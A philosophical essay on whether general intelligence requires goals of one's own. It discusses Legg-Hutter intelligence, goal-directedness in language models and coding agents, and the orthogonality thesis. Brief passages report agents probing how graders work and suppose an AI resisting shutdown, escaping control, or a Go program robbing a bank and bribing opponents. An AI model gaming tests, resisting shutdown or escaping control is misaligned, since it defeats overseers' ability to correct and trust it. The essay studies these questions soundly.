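Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the weighted sum of how well an agent does in different environments, also depends on goals. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that they reached their informal definition by finding what existing definitions had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they argue that a definition shouldn't be limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals. The sum therefore covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and an environment's weight depends on how complex it is:

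$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

*K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight. The environment responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a numerical reward. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

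Suppose there are only two environments. One has a complexity of 2 and the agent scores 0.9 in it, while the other has a complexity of 5 and the agent scores 0.2:

$$\Upsilon = 2^{-2} \times 0.9 + 2^{-5} \times 0.2 = 0.225 + 0.00625 \approx 0.231$$

Nearly all of this comes from the simple environment. An agent with the two scores swapped would get only about 0.078. Nobody can calculate the full sum in practice because, as McCarthy notes, proving that a program is the shortest possible is an unsolvable problem.

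The environment supplies the reward, so an agent can score well without a goal of its own, and choosing one may lower its score. Suppose the simple environment rewards sorting blocks by colour, and the agent keeps stopping to build towers with them. If its score there falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its total falls from 0.231 to about 0.081, however good the towers are. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent produces its actions. A look-up table like Block's that listed the right action for every situation would score as well as an agent trying to earn the reward.

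In Sutton's own theory, the goal also comes from outside the system. He says in an AIhub interview that intelligence needs a goal and that the modern way to state a goal is as reward. His notes describe this reward as a single number that the agent receives from outside. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that intelligence and related abilities, such as perception and learning, serve to maximise reward. If this is right, an intelligent system needs a goal, but its designer can supply it.

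### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system has a goal depends on its history, because pursuing a goal requires a particular kind of learning or selection. A heart has a function, pumping blood, and can do it well or badly, but it isn't pursuing anything.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. For Dretske, the pecking is now an action, because the bird learned to do it in response to a state that indicates pellets.

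Butlin objects that this would also make AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal patterns indicated a panda. But its training gave it the right answer after each picture, and its own answer didn't affect which picture came next. So it never learned to do one thing for the sake of something later.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning do learn this. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games with only the changing score as feedback. After each action, it corrects its estimate of how valuable that action was by an amount based on

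$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

*R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of the action just taken, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action now available, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key earns no points, but the program has learned that a player with the key can open a door worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the program's current estimate for picking up the key is 0, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program raises its estimate towards 9, and eventually picks up the key because it opens the door.

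On this account, a base model is more like AlexNet, because its predictions during pretraining don't affect the next token, which comes from the text. But when developers reward a model for completing tasks with many steps, an early step earns reward only through what it makes possible later, as with the key. Post-training could therefore give a model goals it lacked as a base model.

But Butlin's condition may be too strict. Dennett had already asked Dretske why learning should matter more than evolution or design. A chess program written entirely by hand can give up a knight to win a queen five moves later. It works out what the sacrifice will lead to and changes its plan when the opponent does something else, and it is hard to see why it would also need to have learned to do this. So James's test seems better for deciding whether something has a goal at all, although a history of learning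 is good evidence that a system will pass it.

### Grades of ownership

Having a goal is still different from having a goal of one's own. Six cases are worth separating:

- An *attributed goal* exists only in an observer's description, like the blue-minimising robot's.
- A *given goal* is one that a designer or user sets and the system varies its means to reach.
- An *instrumental goal* is one that the system adopts as a means to another goal.
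- A *self-generated goal* is one that the system makes up, as when a child with some blocks decides to build a tower as high as the table.
- A *revisable final goal* is something the system wants for its own sake but can question and give up, as when someone who has always wanted to be rich asks whether it is worth the trouble.
- A *survival goal* comes from the system's need to keep itself alive.

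The goal requirement is for independent goals, which a system generates itself and which don't merely serve a goal that somebody gave it. One way to test this is to take away the given goal. Suppose an employee starts learning Spanish because her firm wants someone to deal with customers in Madrid. If the firm drops the plan and she stops, the goal was instrumental. If she carries on and starts reading novels in Spanish, it has become her own. The test isn't perfect, since a faulty vacuum cleaner may also carry on after its owner tells it to stop, though it won't look for another way to clean if someone shuts it in a cupboard.

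| System | Example of a goal | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeping a room at 20 degrees | Attributed |
| Majority-view system | Giving the majority's answer | Attributed, or given in some versions |
| Chess program | Winning the game, and the queen on the way | Given and instrumental |
| Coding agent | Fixing a program, and writing a test for it first | Given and instrumental |
| Employee | Meeting a sales target, learning Spanish, changing careers | All except merely attributed |
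| Bacterium | Reaching sugar | Survival, if it has goals at all |

Whether the majority-view system has a goal depends on how it works. If it only matches wording and counts the matches, a single mechanism explains everything it does, as with the thermostat. A version that tried several ways to work out which answer a difficult source supports would have a given goal. Neither version sets its own goals.

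An employee may sincerely and cleverly pursue the sales target her manager sets while also wondering whether she wants to spend her life selling insurance. So the fact that a system works on other people's goals doesn't show that it has none of its own. It needs an opportunity to show them, and a system that runs only when someone gives it a task may never get one.

The bacterium shows that a system doesn't have to reach these grades in order. Some bacteria swim straight for longer when the sugar around them is increasing, and turn at random more often when it is decreasing. A rule not much longer than the thermostat's could describe this behavior, and the bacterium can't invent a goal or question one. Yet finding sugar matters to it in a way that temperature doesn't matter to the thermostat, because a bacterium that finds no food eventually dies and falls apart, whereas a thermostat doesn't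 need to control the temperature to stay intact.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, draw the line in another place. They distinguish systems that can keep going by themselves from agents whose behaviour is "authentic", meaning that it goes back to what they have experienced and learned as individuals. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. Single-celled organisms keep themselves going but aren't authentic in this sense, because how they react to something like light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. Self-governance, or living by rules one has made, is more demanding still, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil attribute it only to humans.

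Their account explains well why a cat seems to have more control over what it does than a bacterium. But individual experience doesn't make a goal independent. Two chess programs that learned from different games might play in very different styles, but their designers would still have set the goal of winning for both.

### Goals in language models

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have goals even in the weaker senses. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that the models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could tell from the model's internal states alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The model also usually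 produced legal moves. But a program can represent the board and make legal moves without trying to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of desires in what models do. They mention a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as proposer after it had played the responder. They consider such behaviour suggestive but not decisive. It is fairly weak evidence of a desire, because any earlier text can change what a language model writes next, whether or not the model wants anything.

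Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors, are better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and, like James's frog, try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it seems natural to describe such an agent as wanting to satisfy the user, but they give three reasons for caution. The user's prompt supplies the agent's goals. The agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. And, as Millière has argued in other work, training may produce shallow habits that depend on the wording of the prompt, so that the agent has many separate tendencies rather than a unified set of desires.

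The objection about prompts shows only that the goal came from someone else. An employee's tasks also come from someone else, and she can still be trying to complete them. A system that lacks memory can also have a goal now. A patient who can't form new memories still wants lunch, though he would find it hard to pursue a plan for years. The objection about shallow habits is more serious because it casts doubt on whether the system has a goal at all.

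Goldstein and Levinstein think that this kind of instability may be the biggest threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a slight change in wording makes a model pursue something different, it is hard to say what it wanted. One reply they suggest is that each session might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that there might be a stable goal behind all the variation, such as pleasing the user. This second reply needs careful testing, because almost anything a model does could look like an attempt to please someone. Experimenters could remove the software that a coding agent's first plan relied on, and an agent with a stable goal should then switch to another method. They could also give it the original task in different words, and it should keep the same aim.

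Cappelen and Dever (2025) are much more confident, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument, the models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. These abilities don't seem to be enough, since Block's table could do both. But Cappelen and Dever are right that failures don't prove a mind is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and abandon conversations, yet nobody doubts that they want things.

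Some researchers have tried to build "autotelic" agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", which set their own tasks. In 2023, Cédric Colas and colleagues used a language model to propose goals for an agent in a text-based world, break them into steps the agent had already mastered, and judge whether it had reached the goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss later work on self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments for a robot to carry out, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. They classify these laboratories as self-driven but not authentic, because people still prescribe what the system does. In their view, no language model of 2024 was an agent, but one with a suitable memory and tools might become one.

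Autotelic agents generate goals, but it is less clear that these goals are independent. The designers built the agent to practise because they wanted it to have many skills, so its goals may merely serve theirs. Evolution built children to practise too, but it had no plan for them to carry out, as the designers did for the agent. If that plan means that all of the agent's goals were given to it, no deliberately designed system could have an independent goal, however freely it chose. A more reasonable standard is whether the system would keep pursuing a goal that no longer served the designers' purpose.

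In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had pursued aims outside their assignment. Such aims aren't necessarily independent. For example, an agent that has to pass a test may try to learn how the grader works without being asked to. If it stopped trying once the test no longer counted, the goal would be instrumental.

Evidence for the remaining grades is thinner. A language model can criticize almost any goal well, including the one it is working on, but that doesn't show it can give the goal up unless the criticism changes what it does next. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the models have anything like enduring goals or values to revise. Language models also don't have to keep themselves running, since a company pays for their electricity and repairs their computers. An agent that resisted shutdown to finish a task would be protecting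 itself only for the sake of the task.

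## Whether intelligence requires goals of one's own

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they add that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They deny that this counts against the models' intelligence, and their argument is short:

1. An oracle that gave accurate answers, but only when someone asked, would be intelligent.
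2. That oracle would not form any goals of its own.
3. So a system can be intelligent without forming goals of its own.

They also remark that people are both intelligent and autonomous, so it is easy to confuse the two, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of what intelligence is. Will Conner, who summarises these remarks in the discussion under that post, thinks neither addresses the actual concern, and he seems to be right. The first might explain why people believe the goal requirement if it is false, but doesn't show that it is false. The second misses the point because something can be necessary without being part of the thing itself, just as a pulse is necessary for winning a marathon but isn't part of what winning is.

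### Why the oracle waits

A contributor to Leiter Reports objects to the first premise, arguing that a language model has no purposes to hold back while it waits for questions. People who consulted the oracle at Delphi, by contrast, assumed that it had divine purposes and chose to wait.

Chen and colleagues could reply that they define their oracle as a system that answers accurately when asked, whatever the Greeks believed about the real one. But the objection may explain why the premise sounds obvious. Someone who pictures an oracle probably pictures a wise being, and wise beings have purposes. Their example of an alien who talks to us by radio has the same problem, because the alien presumably had a reason for building a transmitter.

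Suppose a brain injury has taken away all of a mathematician's initiative. She sits all day and wants nothing, but when someone gives her a problem, she works on it, notices her own mistake and finds a proof. Few people would say that the injury had destroyed her intelligence, although she can no longer use it without help. A critic may answer that she wants to solve the problem once she hears it. Perhaps she does, but someone else gave her that goal, and it was enough for her to use her intelligence.

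Another contributor to Leiter Reports thinks that models lack goals of their own because of a product choice, not a fundamental limit. Companies want their products to be predictable, and a model that developed its own aims would be a safety risk. If so, it is odd to make intelligence depend on such goals. *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 blog post about question-answering machines, or oracles, asks why an oracle would need human questioners if it knew what they should ask. Suppose a developer adds a clock that asks the oracle every morning what is most worth doing that day, and a robot that carries out the answer. The oracle can now start things without a user. If it is intelligent with the clock and the robot, it is hard to see why it wasn't intelligent without them. A critic could say that it still has no goals of its own, because the developer's daily question supplies one. But then the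 requirement is about where goals come from, not who starts the action.

### Borrowed goals

The contributor who objected to the oracle thinks that where a goal comes from matters a great deal. The argument is roughly this:

1. Competence counts as intelligence only relative to a goal that it serves.
2. If the goal belongs to someone else, so does the intelligence.
3. A system without goals of its own serves only other people's goals.
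4. So any intelligence it shows belongs to other people.

Premise 1 is plausible. Sawing through the branch one is sitting on is stupid for a gardener but sensible for a stuntman who needs to fall. A different contributor to Leiter Reports makes a similar point about skill. A child slapping paint on a canvas might make the same movements as an experienced painter, but only the painter makes them to achieve something. So a skilled system must do one thing in order to do another, but it doesn't matter who chose the final goal.

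In *What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) defends something like premise 2. He argues that a tool shows only the intelligence of the people who design or use it, and that an AI system's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the system is an artificial organism.

Employees and soldiers often use intelligence to pursue goals that other people set. Suppose an officer orders an army engineer to get twenty trucks across a river by morning. The engineer measures the current, finds timber in a barn and works out how much weight a raft will bear. The raft shows the engineer's intelligence, even though the officer set the goal.

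A defender can point out that the engineer has goals of his own, such as staying out of prison and going home. But his plan would be just as clever if he didn't care who won the war. If the defender says that having some goals of one's own is enough, even when the work doesn't serve them, premise 1 no longer supports the requirement, because we judged the plan intelligent relative to the army's goal, not the engineer's.

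The contributor also compares a system without its own goals to a menu, and says the general intelligence would belong to the user who chooses from it. How much the user contributes depends on the question. Someone who breaks a hard problem into a hundred easy steps and asks about each one has done most of the thinking. But if a ten-year-old asks an oracle for a cure for malaria and it works one out, the child has contributed very little of the intelligence involved.

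Premise 3 also needs care, because people didn't choose their basic drives either. Unlike a designer, evolution had no plan for people to carry out, but people can also have goals that somebody planned. Suppose a woman who loves number theory learns that her parents set out to make her love it because they wanted a famous daughter. Her theorems are as clever as they were before she found out. The goal may also be her own by now, since she would keep pursuing it if her parents lost interest, and the same could be true of a designed machine.

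### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't care about anything. Brian Cantwell Smith, who drew on his work, distinguished the reckoning that computers do from judgment, which involves caring whether one has got the world right. "Enactivists" such as Ezequiel Di Paolo, who explain minds through the way living things keep themselves going, connect this kind of caring with being alive. Together, these ideas suggest another argument for the goal requirement:

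1. Judgment, unlike calculation, requires that it matters to the judge whether the judgment is right.
2. Things matter only to a being that has to keep itself in existence.
3. General intelligence includes judgment.
4. So a generally intelligent system has at least one goal of its own, which is to survive.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends a view close to premise 2. He argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and he considers this a fundamental difference between them and algorithms. Bruiger similarly thinks that things matter to organisms because they depend precariously on their surroundings. Giving an AI system a robot body would not be enough to make things matter to it. The robot would have to value events because its existence depended on them, and its parts might have to maintain themselves as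 cells do.

Courts seem to be a counterexample to premise 1, since a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her is supposed to withdraw. But the premise may mean only that she must care about reaching the right verdict, not about who wins. This is more plausible, because a judge who secretly decided by tossing a coin wouldn't be judging. On this reading, though, she doesn't need a personal stake in the case, because her job gave her the goal of deciding correctly and she may not be harmed by a wrong verdict.

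Premise 2 is also hard to reconcile with what people care about. A dying mathematician can still care whether his last proof is correct, although it won't keep him alive. Such concerns probably developed out of the struggle to survive, as enactivists could say, but it doesn't follow that only beings that struggle can have them. Bruiger's own comparison with flight illustrates the difficulty. He writes that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, because both involve the intention to get from one place to another. But an aeroplane flies even though only the people who use it have that intention.

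One could also give a machine something to lose. Suppose engineers wire a weather-forecasting computer to lose power permanently if it makes too many mistakes. If they don't change its program, it will make the same forecasts as before. If they rewrite the program to take the threat into account, it may check its data more often, but they could have achieved this without the threat by programming it to penalize mistakes more heavily. Bruiger could say that the computer still isn't an organism, but it is then unclear what being an organism would add to its judgment.

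He defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive, so all living things are intelligent. This makes the connection between intelligence and survival true by definition. A nettle would be intelligent and the weather computer would not, however good its forecasts were. The definition also can't explain what people mean when they call a crow cleverer than a nettle, since both have survived.

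### When nobody sets the task

Bruiger also observes that solving problems is a different skill from finding the problems worth solving. This is the basis of a better argument for the requirement, which Conner and the contributor to Leiter Reports both suggest:

1. A generally intelligent system is competent in new, open-ended situations.
2. In some of these situations, nobody has set a task.
3. To be competent there, the system has to choose what to do.
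4. So a generally intelligent system can form goals of its own.

This argument should interest even people who hold the performance view. Chen and colleagues' starting definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and Daniel Story complained on Daily Nous that they then dismissed tasks involving the body. One could make the same complaint about goals. Deciding what to work on is a cognitive task that nearly everyone performs, so a system that couldn't do it would be missing something by their own standard. They could leave out a few tasks because the definition says "almost all", but this would be a large omission.

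Conner thinks that if general intelligence requires forming new goals, language models can't have it, even in principle. But even if current models can't form new goals, that doesn't show that no later version could.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, because a system may be able to choose tasks in service of someone else's goals. Suppose a caretaker is looking after an empty house when a pipe bursts. Nobody has told her what to do, but she turns off the water, lifts the carpets and calls a plumber. She has formed new goals in a novel situation and pursued them adaptively, which is what Conner asks for, but all of them serve the owner's goal of keeping the house in good condition. So the argument shows that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals, but not that these goals must be independent.

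The argument would need a case with no broader goal either to close the gap, but it is hard to say what competence would be in such a case. A man alone on an island who wants nothing, not even to stay alive, could build a hut or count grains of sand. Building the hut seems more intelligent, but only because we assume he would rather be dry. If he has no preferences, counting sand is a mistake only if some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Defenders of the requirement could accept this and add that an intelligent being must be able to recognise which goals are better.

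### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine might be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count grains of sand. The exceptions may include self-defeating goals, such as becoming as stupid as possible.

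The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence. That should include a goal that a designer installed and the system never questions, so the thesis counts against the claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own. It doesn't imply that a system could be intelligent without any goal, because it only covers combinations of some level of intelligence with some goal.

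*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. The second is that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any motivation. If one in a million highly intelligent machines cared only about sand, the first claim could be true but the second would be false. Only the first matters here, because even a rare exception would disprove a claim about what an intelligent system must have.

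Whether the first claim is true depends on what "intelligence" means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) explains the thesis in terms of sophisticated means-end reasoning, or working out how to get what one wants. The usual model of such reasoning is decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose a student is choosing between law and music. She thinks she has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in law, which she values at 10, and a 20 percent chance of succeeding in music, which she values at 30. Failure is worth nothing to her in either case. Law has an expected utility of 9 and music has 6, so she chooses law.

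If she learned that her chance of succeeding in music was 40 percent, its expected utility would rise to 12. If she decided instead that success in music was worth 50 to her, it would rise to 10. Decision theory has a well-developed account of how evidence should change probabilities, but a much less developed one of how values should change. If intelligence is only skill at estimating probabilities and choosing actions, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny. The claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own is more plausible if intelligence also includes knowing when to change one's values.

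### Soldiers and generals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and possibly revise them. They do accept the orthogonality thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon criticize a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligent machine would be beyond human control. They think that a machine would need general intelligence to escape control, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

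Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They describe this as moving between narrower and wider "frames".

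Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who worry about such machines suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. They see no reason why a system that can work out what is relevant to its goal couldn't also ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

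This is a good challenge, but the Go program could have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list without changing its goal. It could understand that people consider some things more important than Go, and use this to predict when they will try to turn it off. Similarly, a con man knows that his lies will hurt a widow, but this knowledge doesn't make him stop. He may understand her feelings better than her friends do, because he makes his living by exploiting those feelings.

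They consider a version of this reply in which a system has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They doubt that such insight is possible, and ask whether a superintelligent system could lack motivation altogether. But the con man has plenty of motivation, just not to act on the insight.

Reflecting on a goal may even make a system less likely to change it. In a passage quoted in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, Stephen Omohundro argues that a system able to modify itself would want to make its goals explicit, because otherwise a later modification might accidentally alter them. Similarly, a man who has given up drinking may think about his reasons and write them down so that he won't change his mind on a bad evening.

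Müller and Cannon can point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, but this doesn't show that a being must be able to do so to be intelligent. Most parents could not stop wanting their children to be well, however long they thought about it, and this isn't a defect in their intelligence. Müller and Cannon's general isn't an example of someone with independent goals, because although she chooses which battles to fight, a government may have told her to win the war.

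The dispute also depends on whether some final goals really are better than others. If none are, a system that can't criticise its final goals isn't missing anything. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on this assumption should state and defend it. If some goals are better, a brilliant machine whose final goal is to count sand is missing something important, though one could still call it unwise rather than unintelligent.

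Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concludes that the original argument about the danger of AI survives Müller and Cannon's criticism. Their most useful point for the goal requirement is that a generally intelligent system must be able to step back from a narrow task. Like the caretaker, it may do so for somebody else's purposes.

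### Tools that lead their own lives

Lott and Hasselberger (2024) go further in *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool*, arguing that anything with truly general, human-level intelligence would be able to lead its own life, with its own purposes and an integrated hierarchy of goals. On this view, people who want to build artificial general intelligence as a tool face a dilemma, because a mere tool would lack capacities essential to human-level general intelligence, while anything with that intelligence would be more than a tool, even if it were extremely helpful.

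Part of this dilemma may be a matter of definition. If "the kind of general intelligence humans have" includes leading a life by definition, then no mere tool has it. A company that wants a machine to design drugs and run power stations could accept this and say it never wanted the human kind. The dilemma is a problem for the company only if there are useful tasks that a mere tool couldn't do.

The hierarchy of goals suggests what goals of one's own might be. An assistant has to decide what to do when its goals conflict. Its user can rank them in advance, for example by putting safety above speed, but no list can cover every conflict, much as no table could store every conversation. A really general assistant would therefore have to rank some goals for itself.

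A system could weigh conflicting goals on a user's behalf. The executor of a woman's will may find that she wanted both to keep the family farm together and to treat her three children equally. If the will doesn't settle which matters more, the executor has to work out what she would have wanted. This takes intelligence and a good understanding of how goals fit together, but the executor doesn't need to care about the farm. So a system may need an integrated hierarchy of goals without the hierarchy being its own.

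Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis, connects intelligence with motivation in another way. Guan starts from the view that an intelligent machine is one that performs well for given ends, and expresses its basic form as a measure of performance:

$$P[B(A), E]$$

*A* is the agent, *B*(*A*) is what it does, and *E* is its environment. The agent counts as instrumentally rational if *P* is high enough. The goal is part of *E*, as a possible state of the environment that the agent tries to bring about. As with Legg and Hutter's score, it therefore doesn't matter whose goal it is.

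Guan argues that good performance isn't enough for intelligence. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure a teacher taught, and a homeowner can make a lot of money because neighbourhood prices happen to rise. Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations that generate further motivations, together with the ability to adapt.

The examples count against a simple performance view, but they don't show that motivation is what's missing. The student may desperately want to pass but lacks understanding, and the homeowner may dream of being rich but was just lucky. A better example for Guan would be a man who started hoarding tinned food during a war and still fills his cellar thirty years later. His motivation hasn't adapted to the peace, and this does seem unintelligent. But he wanted the tins to be safe from hunger, so he is failing to adjust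 a means to an end. Someone looking after an army's stores could make the same mistake while serving a goal that isn't their own.

### Whether evaluating sources takes a goal

The arguments so far support a need for some goal better than a need for an independent one. The same may be true of evaluating sources. A historian who compares two chronicles wants to know what happened. If she wanted only to please the duke who pays her, she might never ask whether he really won the battle. This suggests an argument that connects the two requirements:

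1. To evaluate a source is to judge how well it helps one reach the truth.
2. A system that chooses what to believe by this standard is seeking accuracy.
3. Seeking accuracy is having a goal.
4. So a system that can evaluate its sources has, or can adopt, at least one goal.

Premise 2 isn't true of every simple case. The weather program becomes more accurate by halving the weight of any source that turns out to be wrong, but that single rule explains everything it does. The program may not have been seeking accuracy, even though its programmer was. The historian, by contrast, varies her methods. If the chronicles disagree, she looks for letters, and if the letters are missing, she may ask an archaeologist to dig up the battlefield. Her behavior is much harder to describe without mentioning her goal.

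*Dreams of Friendliness* similarly argues that an oracle, a superintelligent machine that just answers questions, would need goals, even though some people propose building one without any. It would need them to decide how to think, including how to gather knowledge, which data matter and how to find an answer among all the possible responses. People overlook this because answering a question often doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who says that it is 7:30 may not notice wanting anything, but they had to look at a watch to answer, and before that they had to buy the watch.

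The post measures this kind of selection by how small a target the machine can hit. If only one possible answer in a million is right, finding it requires as much selection as

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$$

yes-or-no choices. But the target's size doesn't show who did the selecting. Block's look-up table could hit a target this small because its programmers had already chosen the answers. So the argument shows that an oracle needs a goal of its own kind of work, such as answering correctly, only when it faces questions that nobody prepared it for. It then has to decide for itself what to look up, which method to try and when to give up.

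A goal given by someone else seems to be enough for intelligence. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes how the goal of answering questions gives rise to further goals, such as acquiring information and choosing efficient ways to solve problems. These further goals can all be instrumental, and the original goal of answering questions can come from a designer.

However, the given goal may need to include more than "be accurate", because a system with only this instruction could go on checking for ever. Suppose an answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, another check would catch and correct 80 percent of such errors, and the check takes one minute. If *L* is the cost of a wrong answer, measured in minutes, the check is worth making when

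$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times L > 1$$

The check is therefore worth making only if *L* is more than 12.5 minutes. Checking a shop's opening hours isn't worthwhile if a wrong answer would waste ten minutes. But if a wrong answer about the dose of a drug would do harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the expected benefit of checking is 800 times the time it takes. So an evaluator needs some idea of what is at stake, as Haugeland and Smith might have expected, but the time and health at stake can be the user's.

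A goal assigned by others can also make a system worse at evaluating its sources. If developers reward a system only for pleasing its users, it may learn to prefer sources whose claims users want to hear. A goal of one's own can do the same. A court clerk told to find out who owns a field will probably weigh the old deeds more fairly than a neighbour who wants the field.
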